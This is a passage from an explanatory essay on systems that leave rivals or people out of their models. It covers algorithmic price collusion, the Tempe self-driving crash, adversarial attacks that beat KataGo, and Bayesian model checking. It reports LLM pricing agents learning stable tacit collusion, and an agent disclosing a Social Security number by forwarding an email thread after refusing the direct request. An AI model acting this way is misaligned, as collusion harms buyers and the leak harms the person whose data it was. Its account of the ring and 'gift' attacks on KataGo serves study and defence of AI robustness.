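These high prices have a different cause from those in the studies of Cooper, Hansen and Baek and their colleagues, where a seller misjudges its customers because it leaves out the rival's price. A Q-learner in the main experiment gives up only about 0.2 percent of its possible payoff by not making an exact best response, whereas Hansen's least noisy sellers gave up 19 percent. Short-sighted sellers also move towards the competitive price when they take account of each other's prices, while Q-learners need that information to keep prices high. When Calvano and colleagues took away the Q-learners' memory of past prices, most of the extra profit disappeared, because a seller can't punish a price cut it doesn't remember. Making the sellers less patient also reduced the extra profit, to 16 percent at a discount factor of 0.35, and rounding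 to the available prices could account for as much as 12 points of that.

High prices among Q-learners do not prove that they have learned a punishment strategy. In an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learners chose how much to produce, and they restricted output even more without memory than with it. Calvano and colleagues suspect that those learners had failed to find a good strategy. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues later replied, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, to work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes on algorithms that explore mechanically. They maintain that algorithms that explore at random do learn genuine collusion.

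The most practical objection is the training time. At the midpoint of Calvano and colleagues' settings, the learners needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. If a seller changed its price every fifteen minutes, that would take 24 years. Hansen's 2 million periods would take 57 years. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but note that prices start to rise much earlier. A firm could train its software in a simulated market first, but the simulated rival might behave differently from the real one.

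Baek and colleagues add that Q-learning is complicated, that simpler methods outperform it, and that the memory, discount factor and amount of experimentation all need careful tuning to produce lasting collusion. This is fair for memory and the discount factor, but the results varied much less with the learning rate and the amount of experimentation within the range that Calvano and colleagues tested. Extra profits also persisted with more sellers, though they fell to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. With random shifts in demand, they stayed between 70 and 80 percent.

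### Language models and real markets

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on pricing agents built from large language models. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) studies tacit collusion, where sellers coordinate without private messages, and compares the agents' prices with the competitive and joint-profit prices. As the title indicates, automatically improving the agents' instructions can make collusion stable. Such agents probably don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds to discover that they have rivals, because their training text is full of competitors and price wars. High prices among them are therefore weak evidence that they fail to model their rivals.

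Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Hansen and colleagues reanalysed Amazon price records from 2014 and 2015 for the two most prominent sellers of each of 830 products. For some products the two prices moved almost in step, and for others they were nearly unrelated, much as in the low-noise and high-noise simulations. Products with steadier demand, judged by how regularly new reviews arrived, tended to have more closely linked prices and higher prices relative to other sellers. Copying between sellers doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because the median correlation was 0.54 for pairs in which neither seller appeared to use software that tracks competitors, and 0.14 for pairs in which both did.

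Hansen and colleagues do not claim to have shown that their mechanism caused these prices, because they couldn't observe the sellers' algorithms, costs or demand. Other researchers disagree about how strong the field evidence is. Baek and colleagues see "growing evidence" that pricing algorithms can raise prices in practice, while Wu and Zeevi call the evidence sparse. It may be impossible to tell from price records alone whether a seller has overlooked its rival or learned to punish it, since both can produce high prices that move together. An investigator would learn more by checking whether the software records competitors' prices and how it responds when a competitor cuts its price.

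## What has happened when working systems left people or opponents out of their models?

An investigator can read a pricing program's code to see whether it records competitors' prices. It is harder to tell what a self-driving car or a game-playing program has ruled out, because few working systems hold an explicit prior that anyone could inspect. They can still exclude a possibility, usually in one of three ways. The designer may write a list of categories that omits it. The training data may contain no examples of it. Or the designer may switch off learning at release, after which the system can keep repeating the same mistake.

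A designer's list played a large part in the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car in Arizona in 2018. Engineers had written the car's rules about pedestrians by hand. Go programs, which learned by reinforcement learning, have been losing to far weaker opponents since 2022, in large part because their training data was narrow and they had stopped learning.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental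 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The software put each object it detected into one of four categories: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other. It then predicted the object's path from its recent positions and any goal associated with its category. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects in the "other" category had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians had no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away.

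| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
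| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

Whenever the software changed the object's category, it dropped the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. A short run of the woman's positions would have shown that she was crossing from left to right, but the software kept discarding them. Until the last row, every path it predicted had her standing still or moving with the traffic.

The NTSB found that the design had no "consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still predict a crossing from a person's speed and direction if it steadily classified them as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one. Adding jaywalking to the list of pedestrians' goals might therefore not have saved her without other changes. Unlike a warehouse robot with a zero prior, which keeps all its evidence but multiplies it by zero, Uber's software also discarded much of the evidence.

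The software recognised the danger too late to stop the car within its braking limit. When the radar first detected the woman, the car was about 107 metres away and could have stopped by decelerating at less than 2 metres per second squared. When the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 43 mph. Stopping in that distance required about 8.4 metres per second squared, but the software's limit was 7. The software was also designed to wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm. After that it planned only to slow down gradually, because its rules allowed hard braking only if that could still prevent a collision. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

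The prediction model was one failure among several. The NTSB said the probable cause was the supervising employee's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of the employees who supervised the cars, its lack of safeguards against their complacency, the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

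Uber's staff knew that people jaywalk. The company used motorised dummies to train its supervising drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely met real ones. The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, but its crash record did not reveal the gap in the software's model. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, 33 involved another vehicle hitting the test car, and none involved the car hitting a pedestrian.

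After the crash, engineers added jaywalking to the software's list of possible goals and had the software keep an object's past positions when its category changed. They also removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard to soften a crash as well as to prevent one. Uber then simulated the crash with the newer software, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation is good evidence that the engineers fixed this omission, but it is little help in judging what else the list left out, because they knew exactly what to look for.

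### A Go program's unfamiliar opponent

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time of these experiments, learned by reinforcement learning from games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead through possible continuations. During self-play, the search can reasonably model the opponent as choosing moves the way KataGo would, because KataGo is playing both sides.

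Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker had no access to the weights of KataGo's network, but it could feed the network positions and use the output to predict KataGo's replies in its own search. It started with random play against an early version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it improved.

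The first attacker exploited the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rule that KataGo used, stray enemy stones in a territory can deprive a player of its points. The attacker got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well and won. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo did no search. Training the attacker took 0.13 percent as much computing power as training KataGo. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

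The researchers trained another attacker against the modified program, and it found a deeper weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A visit is roughly one position that KataGo examines before making a move. At 4,096 visits per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players, the ring attacker won 97.3 percent of games. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour a move on a good home computer, it still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo.

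KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of a game it went on to lose. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before its opponent captured its stones.

The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. Most of its strength comes from an accurate model of one opponent, KataGo. It kept predicting KataGo's moves when it played two other superhuman programs, and won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Its method transfers more easily than the program does. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of games on a public server.

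Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, at which no opponent could exploit the program. Real self-play, however, visits only a tiny part of the game. If neither copy of KataGo attacks rings of stones, neither loses by misjudging their safety, so the error goes uncorrected, just as a trader who never sends an offer never learns that the stranger would accept it. KataGo then stopped learning, so the mistake became permanent. In the test at 4,096 visits, it lost 973 of 1,000 games, and its weights were the same in the last game as in the first.

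### How far the defences worked

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that searched only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the improved networks, it used a slightly different ring to win 47 percent of games against KataGo searching 4,096 visits per move.

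Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might cause the vulnerability. The table gives the win rates of newly trained attackers.

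| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in self-play, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
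| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was new. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where KataGo cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating earlier board positions.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits of search. According to *Beyond the Board*, the research group's own summary, the 65 percent in the first row fell to 27 percent at 65,536 visits. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers greatly reduces the ring attacker's success rate, which had averaged 70 percent. However, Tseng and colleagues report that a hybrid of this kind remains vulnerable to some ring positions.

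The transformer failed too, so Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program gains little from exploring when its only opponent has identical strength and reasoning. They suggest training against a more varied population of opponents, or updating the program's defences while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

### Is "near-zero prior" a fair description?

A network like KataGo improves most on the positions it trains on most, so the share of training games that contain a ring attack acts a little like a prior. A share of 0.08 percent was enough to neutralise the original attacker, just as a prior of one in a million is enough for the warehouse robot to detect a blatant thief.

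But KataGo has no hypotheses about who its opponent is, and in principle it doesn't need any. Both players see the whole board, and whether the ring can survive correct play doesn't depend on who is attacking it. A program that judged rings correctly would beat the attacker without recognising it as an attacker. KataGo misjudges the position, and Tseng and colleagues found that their transformer also misjudged rings, even on a small 11-by-11 board.

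The defences also failed in a way that a small prior doesn't explain. If a Bayesian learner has the hypothesis "this opponent captures rings", raising the prior on that hypothesis helps against rings of every shape. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on, then lost to rings with a different shape or with different stones inside. These differences are subtle to a human player and don't make the defence any harder. This suggests that the network lacked the general concept of a ring. If so, it had no such hypothesis whose probability could be raised, and "misspecified" seems a better word for it than "dogmatic".

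A reader's comment on *Beyond the Board* suggests another explanation for some of the newer attacks, a "horizon blindspot". The attacker delays the disaster until it is too many moves ahead for the network to detect. That would be a limit on calculation rather than a belief. It fits the attacker whose win rate dropped from 81 to 4 percent when KataGo searched more deeply, but it explains less well the attackers that still win at 65,536 visits.

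### A robotaxi that was too sure

Some recent failures involve a wrong model of other agents instead of a missing one. On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, collided with a car in Las Vegas, and nobody was hurt. The car had been edging towards the road from the side. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it predicted that the car would keep going, but the car stopped to let the robotaxi pass.

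Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" of the other vehicle's behaviour. The fault occurred only at speeds above 40 mph, when another vehicle pulled slowly out of a driveway and then stopped. The software could evidently represent another driver and predict their actions, but it assigned too little probability to the driver stopping. Of these cases, this is the closest to a probability that is positive but too small. Evidence that would have corrected the prediction was due within moments, but a car at 40 mph travels 18 metres every second.

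Zoox identified the cause within three days and had updated all 270 of its vehicles by 17 April. It did not explain in its report how the software came to be so confident, so the confidence could have come from either a designer's rule or a lack of similar cases in the training data.

Other robotaxi failures have little to do with modelling people. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles after some had driven past stopped school buses. The US National Transportation Safety Board was also investigating these incidents. A car could predict everyone's movements correctly and still fail to obey a bus's stop signal.

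### Language models with partners

Language-model agents are programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. Text about people and other programs appears throughout the model's training. An agent that neglects the possibility that others are involved can usually still describe that possibility. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train these models, but the studies below do not trace the failures to it.

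*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) put ten agents in a guessing game in which the feedback depended on the whole group's guesses, and no agent could see what the others had guessed. Many agents used binary search, halving the range of possible answers after each piece of feedback. This works only if the others keep their guesses fixed. Suppose an agent guesses 7 and is told the result is too low, then guesses 8 and is told it is too high. No whole number lies between 7 and 8, so an agent that ignores the others concludes that the feedback is inconsistent, although the simple explanation is that another agent changed its guess.

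One agent wrote that another player's guess might be changing, but that it had no information about it. A second agent also considered this possibility, which was correct, but set it aside because it couldn't compute with it. Given its instruction to use binary search, it reasoned that "we must assume others are constant". Designers often build in the same assumption, but this agent adopted it in the middle of the task.

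*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents working on the same software project. Each agent had to add a different feature in its own copy of the code, and the two could exchange messages at any time. The features were compatible, but the agents often had to change the same lines. Across 652 tasks, pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent assigned both features. Messages reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate.

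Khatua and colleagues identify three causes, one of which is that agents had wrong expectations about a partner's plans and about what the partner had seen. For example, agents overwrote a partner's changes because they believed the two versions would merge cleanly. The other causes were vague or late messages and broken promises, so modeling partners better would solve only part of the problem. Both models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better.

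*Agents of Chaos* (2026) gave agents tools, lasting memory and several people to deal with, and found that they often failed to work out what each person knew or was entitled to know. One agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number, then disclosed it by forwarding the whole email thread that contained it. In another case, agents worried that an attacker had taken over someone's Discord account, but they checked by asking that account to confirm that it was safe. An honest owner and a competent impostor would both say yes, so the answer had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should not have reassured anyone.

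### How far the comparison goes

None of these systems is known to have done Bayesian updating from a prior of zero, so the theorems about Bayesian learners do not apply to them directly. The Tempe software comes closest to having a hypothesis class, because its engineers had listed what each kind of road user might be trying to do. Calling the software's omission a zero prior is still an analogy, and it covers only part of what went wrong. The analogy is looser for KataGo, and it mostly fails for the language-model agents, because they could state the possibility they neglected.

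The resemblance is stronger in practice. After 50,000 trips, Uber's software still assigned no goal to jaywalkers, and KataGo could not learn from 973 defeats. In both cases, people had to study the failure and then change the software or its training. These cases came to light because something went visibly wrong, so they cannot show how common such omissions are in systems that have not yet visibly failed.

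## How can a learner notice that all its hypotheses are wrong?

Uber's engineers fixed the gap in their software only after it had contributed to a death. A learner might find such a gap earlier by checking how probable its observations were under its own model. Bayes' rule doesn't include this check because it only compares hypotheses with one another, and their posterior probabilities add up to one however badly they all fit the observations.

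After ten empty mornings, the robot whose only hypotheses are random loss and a bad mounting is 99.8 percent sure of the mounting. Yet the mounting hypothesis gave ten losses in a row a probability of about six in a million, and the robot's whole prior gave them about six in a hundred million, which is P(E), the denominator in Bayes' rule. The robot uses P(E) only to normalize the posterior, which would have been the same if every likelihood had been a thousand times smaller.

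*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) distinguishes the "Bayesian agent", in practice a piece of software, from the statistician who uses it. The software works as if one of its hypotheses were exactly true, while the statistician is fairly sure that none of them is. Gelman and Shalizi compare the statistician to an employer who cannot fully supervise an employee. The statistician has to check the software's results by methods other than Bayesian updating.

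### Predictive checks

A small P(E) is not enough reason to reject a model. Any particular sequence of 20 flips of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million, so a learner that rejected its model whenever the exact data were improbable would always reject it. The learner needs a summary of the data, called a test statistic, and some idea of the values this statistic would normally take if the model were true.

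Gelman and Shalizi recommend posterior predictive checks, which work as follows:

1. Fit the model to the data in the usual Bayesian way.
2. Draw a hypothesis from the posterior and use it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one. Repeat this many times.
3. Calculate the test statistic T for the real data, y, and for each simulated data set, y_rep.
4. Find how often the simulated value exceeds the real one. This estimates the p-value, Pr(T(y_rep) > T(y) | y).

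If large values of T indicate a poor fit, a very low p-value means that the model would hardly ever produce data like the real data. Gelman and Shalizi generally prefer graphs to p-values because a graph can also show how the model fails. One of their examples is a study of how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias in US state legislatures. The first model assumed that redrawing shifts the bias by a constant amount. A plot showed that earlier bias predicted later bias much less well in states that had redrawn their districts. Redrawing mainly reduced bias towards either party, which the first model could not represent. The plot showed that this model was wrong without anyone having to specify a better one first.

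Some Bayesians reject tests of this kind. In a textbook quoted by Gelman and Shalizi, Mark Schervish writes that pure significance tests have "no role to play in the Bayesian framework", because anyone who takes other models seriously should include them in the prior. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can list every model that might be correct. They add that by 1900 physicists had enough anomalies to know that something was wrong with Newtonian physics, although relativity and quantum mechanics did not yet exist. This reply seems right, and it matters most when a learner is modeling opponents, because their strategies are especially hard to list.

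### Twenty alternating flips

Suppose a learner models a coin as having an unknown bias, with a uniform prior, and sees 20 results that strictly alternate. If it checks the number of heads, it finds ten, exactly as its fitted model predicts. The number of switches between heads and tails is more informative. A fair coin has a one-half chance of switching at each of the 19 opportunities, so the chance of 19 switches is (1/2)^19, or 1 in 524,288. Averaged over the learner's posterior, which still allows for some bias, the chance is about 1 in 728,000.

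A learner that searches for patterns will eventually find one by chance, so it should correct for the search. If it tried a thousand statistics before it counted switches, it can multiply the p-value by a thousand. For a fair coin, the corrected p-value is still only about 1 in 524, so the learner should reject the model.

The learner next needs a wider model. Gelman and Shalizi like to expand a failed model so that the old one becomes a special case. Here the learner can add an unknown probability that each flip differs from the last, which equals one half for a fair coin. With a uniform prior on that probability, after 19 switches out of 19, the next switch has a probability of 20/21, or about 95 percent. The learner should then test the new model on fresh flips, since it chose this model to fit the old ones.

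If the "coin" is the Matcher's opponent, the Matcher should also break its old rule in round 21 and show tails instead of heads. If the opponent keeps to the pattern and shows tails too, it probably isn't reacting to what the Matcher actually shows, but if it shows heads, it may be. A few more such rounds would guard against a fluke.

### Testing a model of another agent

A model of an agent usually gives different probabilities in different situations, so simple counts are of limited use. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, designed a test for this case. They illustrate the problem with an agent that has three possible actions:

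| Round | Hypothesised probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Actual action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 |

One score divides the probability of the actual action by that of the most probable action, then averages over rounds. In round 1 this is 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. The average over the five rounds is 0.47, whereas an agent that followed the hypothesis would average 0.81.

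To judge whether such a gap is too large, their program uses the hypothesis to generate imaginary records of the agent's actions. It takes one of these as a reference and calculates the average difference between the real record's score and the reference's score over the interaction so far. It does the same for N other imaginary records and fits a bell-shaped, possibly lopsided curve to the results. It rejects the hypothesis if the curve's height at the real record's value is less than 1 percent of its peak. The program can also combine several scores.

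Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the test on agents whose action probabilities changed at random, regardless of anyone else's moves. They ran 1,000 interactions of 10,000 rounds, half with a correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one, for agents with 2, 10 and 20 actions. With most combinations of scores, the program nearly always made the right decision. Fifty imaginary records were enough, and one update took less than ten milliseconds. The exception was a score that compared only the overall frequencies of actions, which rarely exposed a wrong hypothesis because all these agents used every action about equally often in the long run. For the same reason, counting heads does not reveal an alternating pattern in coin flips.

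The results were worse for agents that adapt. In 78 small games, the program generally accepted correct hypotheses but failed to reject many wrong ones. It tested only the behaviour that its own moves brought out, and a false hypothesis might be wrong only about situations that never arose. When the testing agent acted at random, accuracy improved greatly, especially against agents that followed decision trees. Accuracy stayed fairly low against agents controlled by neural networks, some of which had almost identical probabilities. A robot that stays out of the north aisle therefore won't discover its error by testing its forecasts more carefully.

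### Players who draw a new model at random

A learner that rejects its model of an opponent needs another. Foster and Young, who had proved that exact optimisers sometimes cannot learn to predict each other, suggested a surprisingly crude solution in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003). Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, gives a simple version for two players. Each of them does the following:

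1. Draw a model of the opponent at random. The model is a fixed probability for each of the opponent's moves.
2. Play a smoothed best response, which favours the better moves but never switches abruptly between them.
3. In each round, start a test with probability 1/s, where s is a large number.
4. During a test, record the opponent's moves for s rounds. If their frequencies differ from the model by more than a tolerance τ, return to step 1. Otherwise keep the model.

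For any game and any ε > 0, if the test length s is large enough and the tolerance τ is small enough, the players' behaviour is an ε-Nash equilibrium in at least a fraction 1 − ε of all rounds. If they lengthen the tests and tighten the tolerance slowly enough, the probability that their play is close to a Nash equilibrium approaches one. Players don't need to know anything about each other's payoffs or strategies. Foster and Young add in their 2002 working paper that any player whose best response depends on the opponent learns to predict that opponent to within ε.

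The search works because bad models tend to fail their tests. If the Matcher thinks that its opponent nearly always shows heads, it will nearly always show heads itself. The Mismatcher's tests will then push the Mismatcher towards tails, and the Matcher's model will fail. The players keep drawing new models until both have one that is roughly right about how the other is now playing, after which rejections become rare. An unlucky sample can still restart the search, so the result guarantees only that the players spend nearly all their time near equilibrium. Foster and Young's earlier impossibility result doesn't apply, because smoothed responses are only approximately optimal.

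Gelman and Shalizi mention that this approach sounds unpromising but could work surprisingly well. It may take a very long time, though. In matching pennies, a random model has a one in ten chance of putting the probability of heads within 0.05 of one half. If the game has ten moves and the opponent plays each equally often, a random model has less than a 1 in 2,700 chance of being that accurate about every move. Both players also need good models at the same time. In Yang and Wu (2025), *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, players sometimes replace a model even when it has not failed a test, and they do this less often when their payoffs are high.

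Like a count of heads, the simple version can miss a pattern in the opponent's play. An opponent that strictly alternates between heads and tails passes a test of whether it shows heads half the time. This does the Matcher little harm, because its smoothed response to a fair coin is close to a coin toss, but the Matcher misses the chance to win every round.

### Choosing the next prior

Random drawing discards anything the learner already knew about which models were plausible. *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2012) describes a learner that keeps this information in a second-order belief, a probability distribution over possible priors. The learner starts with the most probable prior and updates it by Bayes' rule as long as new information had a probability above some threshold under that prior. Otherwise, it updates the second-order belief and switches to the prior that is now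 most probable.

Suppose the robot's second-order belief gives 90 percent to random loss, 7 percent to a bad mounting and 3 percent to a thief, with nightly loss rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Its threshold is 0.005. Two empty mornings have a probability of 0.01 under random loss, which is above the threshold, so the robot keeps that model, although updating its second-order belief would already make the thief the most likely explanation. A third empty morning lowers the probability to 0.001, which is below the threshold. The robot then updates its second-order belief to 89 percent for the thief and uses only the thief model from then on.

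An ordinary Bayesian would average over all three models and change its forecasts gradually. The sudden switch is intentional, because Ortoleva aims to describe how people overreact to unexpected news. The rule also works when the evidence had probability zero under the first prior. Ortoleva's 2010 working paper requires at least one prior on the second-order list to give each possible event a positive probability. The learner therefore still needs a list, and the rule cannot add an opponent that every prior on the list leaves out.

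Ba's *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* studies people who compare their model with competing ones, and shows that they can keep a wrong model despite infinite data, even when the correct model is among the competitors. Whether they keep it depends on how well it predicts the outcomes that occur in equilibrium and on how tightly the prior concentrates around that equilibrium.

### Beliefs about events with probability zero

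Philosophers and game theorists have other ways to avoid dividing zero by zero. Karl Popper treated conditional probabilities as basic instead of deriving them from a ratio. A Popper function assigns a probability to A given B directly, even if B has probability zero, subject to the multiplication rule

P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C).

If P(B | C) is zero, both sides of the product rule are zero whatever the value of P(A | B and C), so the learner can choose that value freely. A robot that gives probability zero to finding a locked shelf empty can still assign an 80 percent chance that somebody has a key if it does find the shelf empty. Roger Myerson's conditional probability systems apply much the same idea to games.

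A lexicographic belief, a concept Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel developed in 1991, is an ordered list of probability distributions. The learner uses the first distribution until something happens that had probability zero under it, then moves to the next one that gives the event positive probability. Before then, the learner uses the later distributions to choose between actions that are equally good under the earlier ones. For example, a robot that is certain there are no thieves might still lock the shelf if locking it takes no time or effort.

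Both approaches require the learner to decide in advance what it would believe after an event it considers impossible. They also help only when the evidence had probability zero, and an empty unlocked shelf did not. Ortoleva's rule covers the empty shelf too, if the threshold is above zero and another prior allows for the thief.

### A place for "none of the above"

A learner could reserve some probability for "something else" instead of listing every possibility. Abner Shimony called this the catch-all hypothesis, but it doesn't predict anything definite. Suppose the warehouse robot gives 1 percent to "something else", another 1 percent to a bad mounting and the rest to random loss. After ten empty mornings, the posterior for "something else" is about 99.998 percent if it predicts losses as well as the thief hypothesis does, and about 0.002 percent if it predicts them only as well as random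 loss. Gelman and Shalizi therefore reject the idea that adding a "none of the above" option is a small technical fix.

In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) represent the catch-all's probabilities with symbols and don't assign them numbers. In their "open-minded Bayesianism", a learner normally calculates as if one of its stated hypotheses were true. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, the learner adds it to the list and scales down the probabilities of the others, keeping the ratios between them unchanged. One version lets the learner give the new hypothesis any posterior. In the hybrid version, the learner takes the new hypothesis's prior out of the catch-all's share and then updates it on all the past evidence.

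*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) proves that these versions lose the guarantee that, once the true hypothesis is on the list, forecasts will converge to the truth. The guarantee survives if the number of new hypotheses has a finite limit, but it can fail if the learner keeps adding them forever. The first version fails easily. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time and the learner already has that hypothesis. If it keeps adding new hypotheses on which the next flip is certain to be tails, and gives each a posterior of 20 percent, its forecast for tails keeps returning to at least 20 percent instead of converging to 10 percent.

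The hybrid version fails because people can fit a hypothesis to the past. Suppose the coin is fair and the learner has seen 20 flips. Someone then proposes a hypothesis that gives those exact 20 results probability 1 and gives heads a 90 percent chance on the next flip. It fits the past about a million times better than the fair coin does. Even with a prior of 1 in 10,000, it beats the fair coin by about 100 to 1, and the learner's forecast for heads jumps to nearly 90 percent. Later flips will discredit this hypothesis, but by then someone can have proposed another. Because the catch-all has a limited share of probability to give out, the priors of successive new hypotheses must shrink. But if each prior is half the last, waiting one flip longer each time makes up for it.

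Sterkenburg and de Heide fix this by giving new hypotheses no credit for old evidence. The learner treats each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the learner did. The new hypothesis's posterior therefore starts out equal to its prior, so the hypothesis with a prior of 1 in 10,000 can shift the next forecast by at most about 0.0001. Because the total prior available to new hypotheses is limited, they cannot distort the forecasts forever. Once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis, the learner's forecast for the next observation converges to the truth with probability one.

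This caution slows the learner down when the new hypothesis is a good one. A learner that thinks of alternation after 20 alternating flips, and gives it a prior of 1 percent, needs seven more switches before alternation overtakes the fair coin. That delay seems reasonable, but Sterkenburg and de Heide do not say when a learner should look for new hypotheses or where it should find them. A failed predictive check could signal when to look. The learner or its designer would still have to think of the right hypothesis about an opponent.

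### Does abandoning Bayes' rule cost anything?

Any threshold for rejecting a model is somewhat arbitrary. A robot that tests a correct model on fresh data every day at the 1 percent level will reject it three or four times a year on average. The designer can at least choose the level by weighing the harm from a false alarm against the harm from missing a thief.

A more theoretical objection is that a learner who departs from Bayes' rule accepts sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, proves that this loss is small if the departures are rare. It is at most the probability the learner initially gave to abandoning its model, multiplied by the most it would stake.

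Suppose a learner believes a coin is fair but will change models if the first 20 flips alternate between heads and tails, and will then give a 95 percent probability to flip 21 continuing the pattern. Before the first flip, a bookmaker who knows this buys a bet from the learner for 50p. The bet pays £1 if flip 21 continues the pattern, and is called off unless the first 20 flips alternate. If they do alternate, the bookmaker sells the bet back for 95p, and the learner loses 45p whatever flip 21 shows. Otherwise neither side loses anything. The bookmaker can add another bet that the learner considers fair, so that the learner loses the same amount in every outcome, but that amount is 45p/524,288, or less than a ten-thousandth of a penny. If the original bet paid £1 million instead of £1, the sure loss would be about 86p. By comparison, the Matcher lost 20 pennies in 20 rounds while always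 following Bayes' rule.

Weinstein's bound depends on the overall chance of abandoning the model, so a threshold on each event's probability is not enough. Under the fair-coin model, every sequence of 20 flips has a probability of about one in a million. A learner that changed its model after any sequence with a probability below 1 in 100,000 would change it whatever the 20 flips were. Weinstein criticises Ortoleva's rule on these grounds, and adds that the rule's axioms allow almost any threshold below one.

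### An opponent who knows the test

An opponent who knows which statistic the learner tests can keep it from reaching extreme values. The Matcher would do better to test its own wins and losses than the number of switches, because an opponent can't take its money without affecting those results. If it tests at the 1 percent level whether its losses are consistent with even odds, it will reject its model after 63 or more losses in 100 rounds. A careful opponent can therefore win 62 rounds and lose 38, gaining 24 pennies.

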